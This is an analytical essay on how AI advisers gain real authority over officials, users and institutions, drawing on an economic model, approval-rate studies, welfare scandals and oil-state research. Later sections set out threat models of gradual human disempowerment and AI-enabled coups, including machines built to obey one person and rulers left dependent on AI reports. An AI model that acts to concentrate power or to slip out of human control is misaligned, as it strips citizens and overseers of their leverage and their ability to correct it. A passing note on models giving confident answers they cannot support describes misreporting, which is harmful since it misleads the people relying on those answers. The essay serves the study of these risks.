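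An adviser can have great power without being especially intelligent. If a ruler always obeys him, the state does whatever he recommends, even though he has no soldiers and no right to decide. Donald Regan, President Reagan's former chief of staff, wrote in his 1988 memoir that the White House had checked nearly every major move with an astrologer in San Francisco. She influenced the president's timetable because his wife, Nancy, trusted her, and horoscopes cannot have justified that trust. People obey advisers whose judgment they believe in, and they can believe in it much more or much less than the adviser's ability warrants.

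Dahl's formula also implies that a ruler can obey an adviser who has no power over him. If the ruler would have signed a treaty anyway, the adviser who recommended it had no power over that decision. If the ruler had a 10 percent chance of signing without the advice and was certain to sign with it, the adviser's power was 0.9. An observer who only counted how often the ruler agreed could not tell these cases apart, and would learn more from the occasions when the ruler had wanted something else.

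## How advice becomes decision when people keep the right to decide

A ruler who signs whatever his adviser puts in front of him can still refuse to sign. Economists would say he has formal authority, the recognised right to decide, while the adviser has real authority, actual control over the outcome.

Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, explain how one party can hold the right to decide while another actually controls the decision. In their examples, shareholders have limited control over their board, top executives may dominate the board, and those executives often approve whatever the company's divisions propose. Similarly, a country's president really controls only a few of the executive branch's decisions. An AI system could take the adviser's place in any of these arrangements without anybody changing a law.

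### How many cases the adviser settles

In Aghion and Tirole's model, one party has the right to choose and another investigates the options. Suppose an officer decides benefit claims and an AI system investigates them for her. The officer understands a claim well enough to judge it with probability E, and the AI does so with probability e. When she understands the claim, she makes her own choice, whatever the AI recommends. When only the AI does, she approves its recommendation. When neither does, the claim waits. The AI therefore settles this share of all claims:

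(1 − E)e

If the officer understands 30 percent of claims and the AI 95 percent, the AI settles 0.70 × 0.95, or 66.5 percent of them. If a backlog then leaves her time to understand only 5 percent, the AI settles 0.95 × 0.95, or about 90 percent, even though her job title and legal powers haven't changed.

| | Officer understands 30% | Officer understands 5% |
|---|---|---|
| She makes her own choice | 30% | 5% |
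| She approves the AI's recommendation without being able to judge it | 66.5% | 90.25% |
| The claim waits | 3.5% | 4.75% |
| Her average result if she and the AI favour the same choice 9 times in 10 | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| Her average result if they favour the same choice 5 times in 10 | 0.63 | 0.50 |

In the last two rows, a claim scores 1 if it ends as she would have wanted with full knowledge and 0 otherwise. The backlog removes most of her remaining control in both rows, but it harms her results much less when the AI usually favours what she would have chosen. An official can therefore lose real authority for years without noticing anything wrong.

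The calculation depends most on the assumption that an officer who does not understand a claim follows the advice. In the model she has good reason to, because guessing risks a very bad option, while even a recommendation that suits the adviser better than it suits her leaves her no worse off than doing nothing. Aghion and Tirole mention in a footnote that if some recommendations might harm her, she could withhold approval until the adviser produced evidence that ruled out the harmful options. Even an uninformed officer can use formal authority this way if she can check the evidence easily.

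The model also assumes that an adviser who does not understand a case admits it. Language models sometimes give confident answers to questions they cannot answer. In the first example, an officer who follows those answers too will leave 70 percent of claims to the AI, including some on which it is only guessing. The model also leaves out cases that people partly understand. An officer who has skimmed a file may miss a subtle mistake but notice that the claimant is listed as 140 years old.

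Aghion and Tirole show that a boss can gain from being too busy to interfere, because subordinates work harder on ideas that nobody is likely to overrule. This benefit probably does not carry over to machines, because ordinary software performs the same however often people overrule it. An overloaded official who relies on software therefore loses control without gaining extra effort.

### Why people check a good adviser less

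Time pressure is only one reason for E to fall. In the model, the benefit to the officer of informing herself about a claim is

(1 − αe)B

where B is what the right decision is worth to her and α is the chance that the AI's favoured choice is also hers. Suppose α is 0.9. With an AI that understands half of the claims, informing herself is worth 0.55B. With one that understands 95 percent, it is worth 0.145B, or about a quarter as much. A sensible officer with other work to do will check the better system less, and may end up with less control over her decisions because the technology has improved.

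Records of how programmers supervise AI agents are consistent with this. Claude Code, an Anthropic product that writes and runs software, can ask the user to approve each action. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97 percent of these requests.

A 97 percent approval rate does not by itself show who is deciding. One user might understand every request and agree with 97 percent of them. Another might understand only 30 percent of the requests, refuse a tenth of those, and approve the rest without understanding them. She would also refuse 3 percent of the total, though she would have refused 10 percent if she had understood them all. To tell these users apart, somebody has to slip in a request that an informed person would refuse.

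Anthropic had a research company test this with 1,053 paid participants. Partway through a coding session, they were asked to approve a clearly dangerous command, and 143 of them, or 13.6 percent, refused. About 17 percent refused when the command came early in the session, but only about 5 percent did after 50 or more earlier requests, as low as in the example of the officer with a backlog. The participants worked in a practice environment where they had little to lose, and people might take more care with their own files. Anthropic also had a commercial reason to publish the result, since it was about to replace most of these requests with an automatic check.

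Users seem much more attentive when Claude presents a plan for the whole task. They reject 39 percent of these plans, though some of the rejections may be requests for small changes. A plan comes before the work starts and concerns what the user wants, which the user knows better than Claude does. Requests to run commands come repeatedly during the work and concern technical steps whose effects are harder to judge. People may therefore keep real authority over the purpose of a project after losing it over most of the steps, and one of those steps can be a dangerous command.

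Experienced users let Claude act without approval more often, but they also interrupt it more. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude act without any approval in about 20 percent of sessions, compared with more than 40 percent for people with 750. Newer users interrupted Claude in 5 percent of its turns, and experienced users in about 9 percent. Aghion and Tirole call a similar arrangement contingent delegation, in which the subordinate needs no permission to start and the boss steps in only when continuing would likely do more harm than reversing course.

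This can preserve real authority if the user notices mistakes in time and can undo them. Anthropic judged only 0.8 percent of the actions in a separate sample to be irreversible, but nearly half of that sample was software engineering, where people can usually restore an earlier version. A benefits office cannot so easily make up for the months a family spent without money. Interruptions are an imperfect sign of supervision. In about a third of them, people supplied missing information or corrections, while 17 percent happened because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. People had some involvement in 87 percent of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67 percent on the most complex, where an independent check would be hardest and perhaps most useful.

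### Handing over private decisions

People can also give up real authority over their own lives. Nobody else has the right to decide what a man writes to his girlfriend, but he can ask a chatbot for the words and send them unread. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) searched 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week of December 2025 for cases like this, where the conversation might lead the user to form false beliefs, make moral judgments that were not really their own, or act against their values. One AI model removed clearly irrelevant conversations, and a stronger one rated the rest from "none" to "severe".

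In one group of conversations, users repeatedly asked what to say to someone they were attracted to. Claude wrote the messages, chose the emojis and told them to wait three or four hours before replying. The users appeared to send the messages with few or no changes. Some people who sent messages drafted by Claude later regretted it and said things like "it wasn't me".

Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a serious risk of false beliefs, appeared in 0.076 percent of conversations. In 0.018 percent, there were signs that someone had actually acted against their own values. At that rate, 100 million conversations a day would include about 18,000 such cases. The researchers regard these figures as a minimum, because people who regret a message may never tell the chatbot. Moderate or severe risks of any kind appeared in about 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle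 but in less than 1 percent of those about software.

These percentages do not measure how often people let Claude decide. Sharma and colleagues do not count deference as harmful in itself. A driver who follows satellite navigation gives up choosing the route but still gets where she wanted to go. Their view seems right, and it matches the model, in which people lose little by following a well-matched adviser. It also means that AI could settle a large share of everyday decisions while the study's figures stayed low.

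Users rated the riskier conversations more favourably than average, so a company that trains its models on users' immediate approval could unintentionally encourage the habit. But most of the study's own ratings came from an Anthropic model judging conversations with other Anthropic models. Its ratings were within one step of human raters' more than 95 percent of the time, a fairly loose standard on a four-step scale.

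### When people ignore the machine

Officials do not always follow an automated adviser. A 2011 Kentucky law required judges to consider a risk score before setting bail. Defendants with low or moderate scores were to be released without having to pay, unless the judge gave a reason for deciding otherwise. In a 2018 study of more than a million cases, the economist and law professor Megan Stevenson found that judges changed how they set bail a great deal at first but released only slightly more people before trial. Even that increase shrank over the following years, as judges often departed from the recommendation and returned to their old habits.

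The Kentucky tool was a simple checklist, and the judges may have thought they knew better. They also had more reason to fear wrongly releasing someone than wrongly jailing someone. Newspapers can name a judge who releases a person who then commits a violent crime, but nobody can ever prove that a person the judge jailed would have done no harm.

Fear of blame can just as easily lead an official to accept advice. Suppose an officer would face a penalty of 10 for wrongly overruling the AI, because the decision was hers alone, and a penalty of 4 for wrongly following it, because everyone else follows it too. If she thinks there is a 60 percent chance that the AI is wrong, her expected penalty is 0.4 × 10, or 4, for overruling it and 0.6 × 4, or 2.4, for following it. To minimize her expected penalty, she will follow advice that she thinks is probably wrong, and overrule the AI only when she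 is more than 71 percent sure that it is wrong. A surgeon who is personally liable for following bad advice would have a lower threshold.

Seeing a machine make a mistake also makes people less willing to use it. In experiments published in 2015, the psychologists Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey found that people who had watched a statistical model make forecasts were less likely to choose it over a human forecaster, even when they had seen it outperform the human. Mistakes in a bail decision or a diagnosis may take much longer to discover than those in a forecasting game, and some are never discovered.

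People who are short of time may approve whatever a machine proposes or ignore its advice, depending on which is easier. Programmers in a hurry approved nearly all of Claude Code's requests, because clicking "approve" let them get on with their work. Penda Health, which runs clinics in Nairobi, first gave its clinicians an AI tool that they had to consult themselves, so they could carry on without it. TIME reports that they used it in only about half of visits, because they had no time to read the advice or felt they did not need it. Whoever designs the system decides whether following or ignoring the advice is easier, and so has a good deal of influence over how often it takes effect.

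Penda then redesigned the tool to run in the background. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support* (2025) explains that the new version, AI Consult, rates what it finds green, yellow or red and interrupts only when it detects a likely error. OpenAI, which supplied the model and helped run the study of the tool, reports that the study covered 39,849 visits at 15 clinics. Clinicians who had the tool made 16 percent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 percent fewer treatment errors, according to iAfrica. They could still ignore it, and two patients died whose deaths might have been prevented if clinicians had followed the alerts.

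A later randomised trial at Penda included 9,691 patients and 103 clinical officers, mid-level practitioners who provide much of Kenya's primary care. According to epocrates, reviewers who did not know which officers had used AI judged the AI group's diagnoses more appropriate and its treatment plans sounder. But treatment failed for 2.2 percent of patients in the AI group and 2.0 percent in the other, and chance could easily explain the difference. The advice evidently influenced what clinicians did, but it made no measurable difference to how patients fared over the next two weeks. With so few failures in either group, a small benefit would have been hard to detect.

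An accurate system can also have no real authority because nobody acts on its findings. *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (Bullock, Hammond and Krier, 2025) cites a field evaluation in which a model identified fraudulent firms and inspectors confirmed that the firms did not exist. The tax department still followed up slowly and inconsistently because it had no clear procedure for doing so. Similarly, the American cities stopped sending letters that had worked because sending them was nobody's job.

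### Judges with a chatbot

Pakistan has fewer than two judges for every 100,000 people, compared with 22 in the European Union, and had 2.26 million cases pending in 2024. If overwork makes people approve whatever a machine writes, it should happen in Pakistan's courts. For *Courts of Tomorrow*, Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026) built a legal assistant called JudgeGPT on Pakistani statutes and rulings, and randomly assigned 1,559 trial judges to three groups. One group got the assistant and training in how to use it, another got the assistant and a general course on technology and law, and the third got only the general course.

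Districts with more judges from the first group resolved more cases. For a district with typical exposure, the estimated gain was 1,848 cases a year, or 6.3 percent. Appeals fell slightly, and the quality of the written judgments did not seem to get worse.

The specific training made judges use JudgeGPT about four times as much. It also led them to ask it less often to write whole texts or answer open-ended legal questions, and more often to summarise material or improve their own drafts. *Pakistani judges give their verdict on JudgeGPT* (2026) reports that training reduced "inappropriate delegation". So people can use an AI system more while handing over less of the decision to it.

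The trial does not show how often JudgeGPT changed who won a case. Mehmood and colleagues think summaries are more likely than complete drafts to preserve a judge's control, which is probably true if the judge has also read the evidence. But a judge who reads only the summary depends on JudgeGPT for the facts as well as the wording. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, she may believe she understands the case when she knows only the information her adviser selected. Appeals might not reveal the problem, because the losing party may not know what the summary left out or may be unable to afford a lawyer.

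The question now arises outside experiments too. The Law Reporters' *Majority of US Federal Judges Now Use Artificial Intelligence, Study Shows* (2026) reports that 60 percent of the American federal judges who responded to a Northwestern University survey said they used at least one AI tool in their work, though few did so every day.

### Institutions that decide through a machine

People often cite Australia's Robodebt scheme as a case of a computer making decisions about people's lives. Between 2015 and 2019, the government took each welfare recipient's yearly income from tax office records, spread it evenly over 26 fortnights, and compared the result with what the person had reported while on benefits. Somebody who earned 2,000 dollars a fortnight for half the year and was unemployed for the other half appeared to have earned 1,000 dollars every fortnight. The system treated the benefits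 as overpaid, and the person had to prove otherwise, sometimes with years-old payslips.

The government raised unlawful debts of at least 1.76 billion Australian dollars against about 433,000 people, according to the federal judge who approved a settlement in 2021. Automation had removed the officer who used to investigate each mismatch before anyone demanded money, so nobody with formal authority was exercising judgment in individual cases.

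But people had chosen the rule and kept it going. Government lawyers had warned in 2014 that averaging might not be lawful. In 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard welfare appeals, ruled that averaged income could not by itself prove a debt. Instead of appealing, which would have tested the point in a higher court, the department carried on as before. Ministers defended the scheme in public. In 2023 a royal commission called it "crude and cruel" and held ministers and senior officials responsible.

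One way to tell whether a machine or an institution made a decision is to imagine replacing the machine with clerks who apply the same rule. Enough clerks with calculators could have produced the same Robodebt letters, though more slowly and at greater expense. The computer made the policy cheap enough to apply to hundreds of thousands of people, but it contributed no judgment of its own.

The Dutch childcare-benefit scandal is harder to classify. The tax authority wrongly pursued tens of thousands of parents for fraud, and from 2013 it used a self-learning model to select applications for checking. Officials made Dutch citizenship one of the model's indicators, but the model learned how to combine them. Amnesty International reported in 2021 that the civil servants who reviewed the high-risk applications received no explanation of the scores. So the model had considerable real authority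 over which families came under suspicion. What happened to those families then depended on a rule, made by people and upheld by courts, that parents who had failed to pay a small part of the childcare costs could have to repay a whole year's benefit. The Dutch government resigned over the affair in January 2021.

A modern language model would usually fail the clerk test more clearly. If an agency tells it to refuse "unreasonable" claims, nobody has written down what it will count as unreasonable in each case, and two models given the same instruction may refuse different people. The agency is still responsible for using the model, but unlike the Australian officials, its leaders could not have listed the refusals in advance, even roughly.

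In Albania, by contrast, a machine has a minister's title, but the prime minister has the formal authority and there is no sign that the machine has any real authority. In September 2025 the prime minister, Edi Rama, introduced a chatbot called Diella as the world's first AI minister and promised that public tenders would be "100% incorruptible". Kayser-Bril, in *AI avatars have been in politics for a decade*, points out that a decree issued the same month made Rama himself responsible for the virtual ministry. In February 2026, Shehu, in *World's first virtual minister in court in Albania*, found that Diella was still a chatbot, and quoted an IT expert who knew of no public evidence that it decided anything.

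That could change once Albania finishes a new purchasing system, which Rama says it is ready to start building. In a speech published in the Media and Information Agency's *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar*, he said Diella would oversee drafting technical requirements, setting price limits and evaluating bids. The government says people will still make the decisions, but an official who receives a ranked list of bids, scored against requirements Diella helped write, may have little left to decide.

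Even then, someone other than Diella might be in control. Kayser-Bril warns that anyone able to alter the code or the training data could favour certain bidders without leaving a trace. IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026) reports that prosecutors accuse senior officials at the agency that developed Diella of rigging tenders, which makes the concern plausible. The case is ongoing, and the tenders under investigation do not include Diella's own development. If someone did tamper with the system, that person would have real authority and the official who signed the contract would have formal authority, while the public blamed the software.

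### What a reviewer needs

A law that requires a human to approve each decision protects only formal authority. To keep real authority, a reviewer first needs time. Suppose an officer has 120 recommendations to approve in an eight-hour day, and reading a file properly takes 20 minutes. She can read only 24, so E is at most 0.2. If the AI understands 95 percent of the cases, it settles at least 76 percent of them, however conscientious she is. Halving her workload to 60 would lower that minimum to 57 percent. The office could also admit that she reviews only 24 cases a day and select the ones where a mistake would do the most harm, along with a few at random in case the AI is wrong about which cases are risky.

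She also needs information that does not come from the system she is checking, such as the original documents or a conversation with the claimant. It probably helps to form a view before seeing the recommendation. In *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026) had health workers at two Nigerian clinics draft a care plan for each patient, then showed them a language model's comments and let them decide whether to revise it. They did this to compare plans made with and without help. Working in the same order would give a benefits office a record of what its officers thought before they saw the machine's recommendation. But it saves less time than reading the recommendation first, and offices usually buy such systems to save time.

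Finally, she needs to be able to refuse without being punished. If she must write a page to overrule the AI but can accept its advice with one click, the paperwork will discourage her from overruling it. So will a manager who treats every override as a mistake, or a daily target that she can meet only by agreeing. Asking for a short reason whether she agrees or refuses would remove some of the pressure. But the power to refuse does little good without time and information, because an officer who overrules a good system on a hunch, without reading the file, will make decisions worse.

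An institution can measure how much real authority its reviewers have by adding a few recommendations it knows are wrong and counting how many they stop. Airports test baggage screeners this way, using software that adds fake weapons to X-ray images. The planted mistakes have to resemble the ones the AI actually makes, since a reviewer who catches absurd errors may still miss plausible ones. The institution also has to be willing to act on the result. If reviewers stop only one mistake in ten, it can give them fewer cases, or conclude that they add little and remove them.

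## Whether people keep their hold on institutions that no longer need them

A benefits office that removes its reviewers because they stop too few mistakes saves their salaries and no longer has to worry about what they might refuse to do. Human staff can strike, resign, leak a document to a newspaper or quietly decline to apply a rule they think is cruel, and a minister has to allow for that when writing the rules. This gives them leverage, which is the influence people have over an institution because it needs their work, taxes, purchases or obedience.

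Suppose a state raises 100 a year, 50 of it from taxes on work. If half the workforce strikes for a year, the state loses 25. Then machines take over most jobs, the state taxes the profits of the machines' owners instead, and taxes on work bring in only 10. The same strike now costs the state 5. If the strikers want a reform that would cost the state 15, giving in would have been cheaper before the change, but waiting them out is cheaper now, even though the workers have kept all their legal rights.

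The example counts only lost taxes. A strike can also stop trains and close hospitals, but that threat weakens too once machines run them. Some people might still keep a great deal of leverage. In one version of Jones and Tonetti's growth model, humans still have to do 3 percent of tasks. If nothing worked without those tasks, the people who did them could stop everything. A few thousand electrical engineers might then win almost any demand, but they might not demand anything for the rest of the population.

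The economist Tyler Cowen doubts that people had much control in the first place. In Marginal Revolution's *Gradual Empowerment?* (2025), he asks when humans were ever in charge, and points out that one individual has almost no bargaining power against a society united against him, with or without AI. This is true, and in the example one striker among ten million also does the state almost no harm. But large groups do have leverage, and governments have had to fear them.

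### The argument for gradual disempowerment

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could lose their leverage over nearly every institution even if no person or machine tries to seize power. Their premise is that economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well but are not guaranteed to. People steer these systems deliberately when they vote or choose what to buy, and unintentionally because the systems depend on farmers, clerks and soldiers, who will not work for long if they are starving or furious. Kulveit and colleagues think this unintended influence is hard to notice because nobody has ever lived without it.

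If machines do the work, people lose influence both as workers and as customers, because a worker who loses her wage also has less to spend. Where a system already rewards something harmful, such as an addictive product, machines may pursue the reward more effectively than people did. Losing influence in one system also makes people more likely to lose it in the others. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that people could end up unable to command resources or influence what happens, and in the worst case unable to feed themselves.

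| | What it needs people for now | What machines could take over | What people could lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Economy** | Work and spending | Most jobs, and decisions about hiring and investment | The threat of a strike or boycott |
| **Culture** | Creating ideas and passing them on | Writing, recommending, teaching and companionship | Influence over which ideas spread |
| **State** | Taxes, soldiers, police and officials | Administration, surveillance and fighting | The chance to refuse an order or withhold consent |

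In the United States, workers have received about 60 percent of national income for over a century, and consumers do about 70 percent of the spending. So for now, people do most of the producing and most of the buying.

Culture also depends on people, though less obviously. A harmful belief can spread, but if it ruins the people who hold it, it tends to disappear with them. The Shakers, an American sect that required celibacy, had several thousand members in the 1840s and now have only a handful. Until now, ideas have needed living, productive followers to last, but that limit would no longer apply if machines could sustain an idea without any human followers. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of sympathetic but critical notes on the theory, describes this as one of the theory's best points.

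Employers have several reasons to replace people with machines. Machines can work all night, and a company can copy a trained one for the price of the computing power. Employers pay a person at least the minimum wage and often social security contributions, but they pay neither for a machine. Automation can also happen faster because people expect it. If students think a machine will soon do a job, fewer train for it, and employers who cannot find trained people buy the machine.

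AI could reduce people's leverage even if it were no good at solving social problems. It would only have to compete with them on cost, speed or quality. A machine that couldn't work out how to bring clean water to a city could still replace the workers at the waterworks. Their union could then no longer block the new water system, so the city might get its pipes, but the union couldn't block a pay cut either. Someone could therefore agree with Fukuyama that intelligence is not what poor cities lack and still expect people to lose their leverage.

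The argument requires AI to compete with people in almost everything, including manual work, and that has not happened. Kulveit and colleagues also distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people live well but have a shrinking say, from absolute disempowerment, in which they struggle to afford land, energy and food because machines can use those resources more profitably. They compare relative disempowerment to the situation of Indigenous peoples in North America, some of whom produce more elaborate traditional art than ever and reach wider audiences, but remain marginal in the countries where they live.

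According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), permanent disempowerment requires that people lose their influence and have no realistic way of getting it back, so dependence alone is not enough. For example, a city depends completely on its water company, but the residents have not lost control of their water if the council can replace the managers.

### When the remedy creates a new dependence

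Kulveit and colleagues argue that using a healthy institution to correct a failing one can move the problem to the healthy one. If machines take people's wages, for example, voters could have the state tax the machines' owners and pay everyone an income. People would then depend on the state. Workers can together threaten to stop paying taxes, but citizens who live on a state payment have nothing to withhold, and the government can threaten to stop the payment. Similarly, a state that protects its citizens from manipulative AI by deciding what machines may say to them gains power over what those citizens hear.

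They also argue that institutions can influence each other. Governments regulate companies, but the tobacco industry spent decades using its money to change the law and public attitudes to smoking. A company that profits from replacing people could spend some of that profit lobbying for rules that let it replace more of them, and would then have more to spend on lobbying.

This shows how the losses could reinforce each other, but not how strongly. Millions of pensioners already live on state payments, and politicians court them more than they court most other groups. Pensioners still have political power because they can vote and because working people expect to need a pension one day. We would need to know whether a state would treat its citizens that well if nearly all of them lived on payments and it needed hardly any of them.

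### What oil money does to governments

The historical case for the theory rests on how states came to share power. David Duvenaud, one of Kulveit's co-authors, told the interviewer Rob Wiblin that liberal democracy is a historical "aberration" that arose because states needed educated, free citizens to compete economically and militarily. If he is right, governments that need their citizens less should be less democratic. Although no state has yet managed without people, some have raised little money by taxing them. Political scientists call a country a rentier state if its government relies largely on income from abroad, usually from oil, which brings in a lot of money and employs few people.

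In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, Ross (2001) tested whether a state's oil exports, as a share of its economy, predicted its democracy score five years later, on a scale from 0 to 10. He used data on 113 states from 1971 to 1997 and controlled for each state's earlier score, average income, the size of its Muslim population and membership of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. He estimated that oil exports lowered the score by 1.5 points in a state as reliant on them as Kuwait or Nigeria was in 1995. Mineral exports had a similar effect, but food exports did not. This fits the idea that people have leverage over a state that needs them, because farming employs many more people and brings the state less money.

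Ross also tested whether taxation explains oil's effect on democracy. States that raised more of their revenue from taxes on incomes, profits and sales were more democratic. When he accounted for this, the estimated effect of oil fell by 17 percent, so taxation may explain part of the effect but probably not most of it. Oil money can also buy supporters and pay for police. Ross quotes the political scientist John Waterbury, who found that harsh taxes in the Middle East had led to revolts, but found little evidence that taxation had made people there demand an accountable government.

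In 2011, however, Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo found no sign that oil kept countries from becoming democratic. They collected data going back to 1800 and compared each country with itself at different times, so that lasting differences between countries, such as a colonial past, could not distort the result. Ross himself reported in a footnote that the effect of oil in his study was no longer statistically significant when he used this method.

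Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalysed Haber and Menaldo's data and concluded that each side was partly right. Before the 1970s, a few foreign companies kept most of the profit from oil in poorer countries. Then governments nationalised the industry and took the profit themselves. Between 1940 and 1980, oil producers and other countries became democratic at almost exactly the same rate. After 1980, the other countries did so at more than twice the rate of the oil producers, and at five times the rate of the larger producers. The timing fits the theory well, because a ruler can do without taxpayers only once he or she controls the oil money.

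The dispute continues. In 2017, the political scientist Ranjit Lall handled gaps in the data differently and agreed with Andersen and Ross. But in *Does Oil Hinder Democratic Development?*, O'Connor, Blanco and Nugent tried additional measures of democracy and other statistical methods and found no robust long-run effect.

The newest test covers the reverse case, in which oil money shrinks. In *Declining Oil Production Leads to More Democratic Governments*, Andersen, Hamang and Ross (2022) followed 36 countries whose production had peaked and then fallen for at least a decade. Ten years after the peak, 33 of them were more democratic. That number exaggerates the effect, because many countries became more democratic in this period anyway. But the 36 countries' democracy scores had followed the general trend among these oil producers until production peaked, and 15 years later they were about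 9 percentage points above it. After the peak, government revenue fell and protests for democracy became more common, as one would expect if rulers had started to need their citizens again.

These studies moderately support the idea that a ruler who does not need citizens' money can ignore citizens more easily. But they mostly concern dictatorships that stayed dictatorships. They provide much less evidence that revenue from other sources destroys an established democracy, which is the outcome many people fear from AI.

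### The intelligence curse and the case of Norway

In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine (2025) apply the comparison with oil to AI. They argue that governments and companies invest in people largely because people repay them in taxes and profits, so schools and universities will stop being a good investment once the money comes from AI. In their view, the government would then have no financial reason to pay for a school, even though many parents would still want a human teacher for their children.

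Drago and Laine expect AI to have a stronger effect than oil. An oil state still needs human soldiers and officials, and its oil will run out one day, so it has a reason to develop other industries. AI could replace the soldiers and officials, and it keeps improving. People without wages cannot buy much, but Drago and Laine argue that companies could still find customers by selling to each other, to governments and to a few very rich owners with large projects, such as settling Mars.

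Outcomes vary widely even among oil states. Drago and Laine cite a comparison by the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog of Oman and Equatorial Guinea, which had similar oil and mineral income per person and had each lived under one ruler since the 1970s. Child deaths in Oman fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, while in Equatorial Guinea they fell only from 263 to 109. Eibl and Hertog argue that rulers who face a credible threat of revolt build welfare states to prevent it. The Omanis seem to have had leverage that didn't come from paying taxes. Drago and Laine doubt that this leverage would survive an army of cheap drones and AI surveillance.

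Norway is the hardest case for the theory. It has saved more than $1.7 trillion of oil wealth, over $300,000 per resident, and is still among the most democratic countries in the world. If governments served people only because they needed their money, Norwegian politicians should have started neglecting voters decades ago.

Drago and Laine answer that Norway had strong institutions before it found oil. It had been a stable democracy since independence in 1905, with little corruption and courts that worked. Ross's estimates also suggest that wealth protects a country. In his model, an oil discovery worth $10 billion a year lowers the democracy score of a country of 20 million people by 0.93 points if the average income is $800, but by only 0.16 if it is $8,000. Most countries that lead in AI are much richer than the second case or have long held elections, so on this evidence many of them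 would be fairly safe.

But Norway still depends on its citizens. About 30 percent of the state's revenue comes from oil. The government puts its oil income into a fund and aims to spend only about 3 percent of the fund each year, so ordinary taxes still pay for most of the budget. Norwegians also staff the ministries and the army. In the example of the strike, Norway is a state whose taxes on work have fallen somewhat, but by far less than the drop from 50 to 10. Norway shows that a good democracy can survive a partial loss of leverage, and perhaps that it can choose to limit the loss by saving most of the new money, but no country has yet shown whether democracy can survive an almost complete loss.

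### Who gains what people lose

Kulveit and colleagues think that much of the power people lose may not go to any human. When the strike in the example loses its force, the government seems to gain what the workers lose, but ministers may be losing influence to their own advisory systems at the same time, and shareholders to the systems that run their companies. Each company lets its machines decide more because its rivals do, and each owner understands less of what the company is doing. They cite the AI researcher Beren Millidge's comparison with the English landed aristocracy, which started in a strong position but lost power to entrepreneurs during the industrial revolution.

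Cowen expects AI to spread widely, since people can already copy leading models cheaply, and he thinks this will leave enough human owners to keep each other in check. Mowshowitz, in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, replies that wide ownership would not help. Even if everyone owned a perfectly obedient superintelligence, people who let theirs act alone would do better than those who insisted on approving each step, so eventually hardly anyone would still be making decisions. This is convincing for share trading, where a second's delay costs money, but less so for a couple choosing a school or a council planning a park, who lose very little by taking a week to decide.

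Other writers expect power to concentrate among a few people, as Wiener feared in 1950. Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, describes a television cartoon in which a superintelligent yogurt takes over the American government. He suggests seeing the yogurt as the small human elite that AI might create, rather than as AI itself, which is how most viewers see it. He considers rule by such an elite unlikely but catastrophic. If the best systems stay expensive and secret, a few companies would control a large part of the world's thinking, and governments would draw those companies into the security services. A company in that position could cut a whole country off from its systems, which Carvalho compares to a national strike, except that a handful of executives would have the leverage that workers used to have.

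In their 2025 report *AI-enabled coups*, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar consider a faster way people could lose their hold on institutions. Even a dictator needs soldiers who will fire and civil servants who will turn up for work. In August 1991, a coup in Moscow failed partly because an elite unit refused to storm the Russian parliament. Machines could remove the need for such cooperation if somebody built them to obey one person, openly or secretly. According to the report, the people most likely to try this are the heads of leading AI projects, heads of state and military officials, and it could happen even in an established democracy.

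A person who had lost her job and her influence might not be able to tell which of these outcomes had happened. She could find out by watching what happens when an owner wants something that puts a company at a disadvantage against its competitors. Suppose the owner of an AI-run shipping company orders it to keep serving a poor island at a loss. If the company obeys and survives, the owner has real power over it, and the islanders' fate depends on a human decision. If the lenders' machines withdraw their credit and the company collapses within a month, the owner had hardly more choice than the islanders did.

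Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring how many major corporate decisions AI mostly makes, and how much money it spends without supervision. High figures would show that people had delegated a lot, but the owner of the shipping company might have delegated everything and still be able to take it back. It would help to record how often people reverse a machine's decision and what they lose by doing so. To detect whether power is becoming concentrated, one could count how many people would have to agree before a leading AI system changed its behaviour. If only three people would have to agree, power has become concentrated, however many people use the system.

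A human takeover using AI could also end with AI holding the real power. A comment on the LessWrong version of *AI-enabled coups* points out that people who seize power with AI have to trust it, because they cannot easily use humans to keep it under control. A ruler with a human army can set one general to watch another and listen to the colonels' complaints, but a ruler who has replaced them all with machines has to rely on machines to check whether the others are loyal. Buying from two rival companies might help, provided their systems did not share the same faults. Otherwise the ruler would keep formal authority while real authority passed to whatever system wrote the reports.

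The same commenter notes that if the machines did hand the country over to the person who gave the order, this would be evidence that people had learned to make AI obey. But the evidence would come from only one occasion, when the ruler's aims and the machines' behaviour happened to agree. The ruler might not discover a conflict between them until nobody was left to ask for help.

### Votes and property

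Many people have influence without being useful to the state. Pensioners, for example, vote and own houses and shares. Even Mowshowitz, who accepts the overall argument, doubts that the link between paying taxes and having a say matters much. He mentions the 47 percent of Americans whom Mitt Romney complained about during the 2012 election, who paid no income tax but could still vote.

But a right protects people only if someone enforces it. A pensioner's vote matters because officials count it, and because soldiers and police would probably not help a president who ignored the count. Those officials and soldiers have parents and expect to grow old themselves. If machines do their work, the pensioner has to rely on whoever instructs the machines. She might be safer with machines built to follow the constitution, since they would refuse bribes and refuse to join a coup, but they would not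 protect her if they were built to follow the president. The objection about votes is therefore strongest if people decide whom these machines obey while governments still need human officials and soldiers.

People who own property may keep their wealth and still lose influence. Suppose the economy grows by 10 percent a year and a woman owns shares that return 10 percent, of which she spends half. After twenty years she is more than two and a half times as rich, but her share of the economy has fallen to about 39 percent of what it was, because companies run by machines have reinvested everything they earned. She has no reason to complain about her standard of living, but when she and such a company want the same piece of land, the company will be able to outbid her more easily each year.

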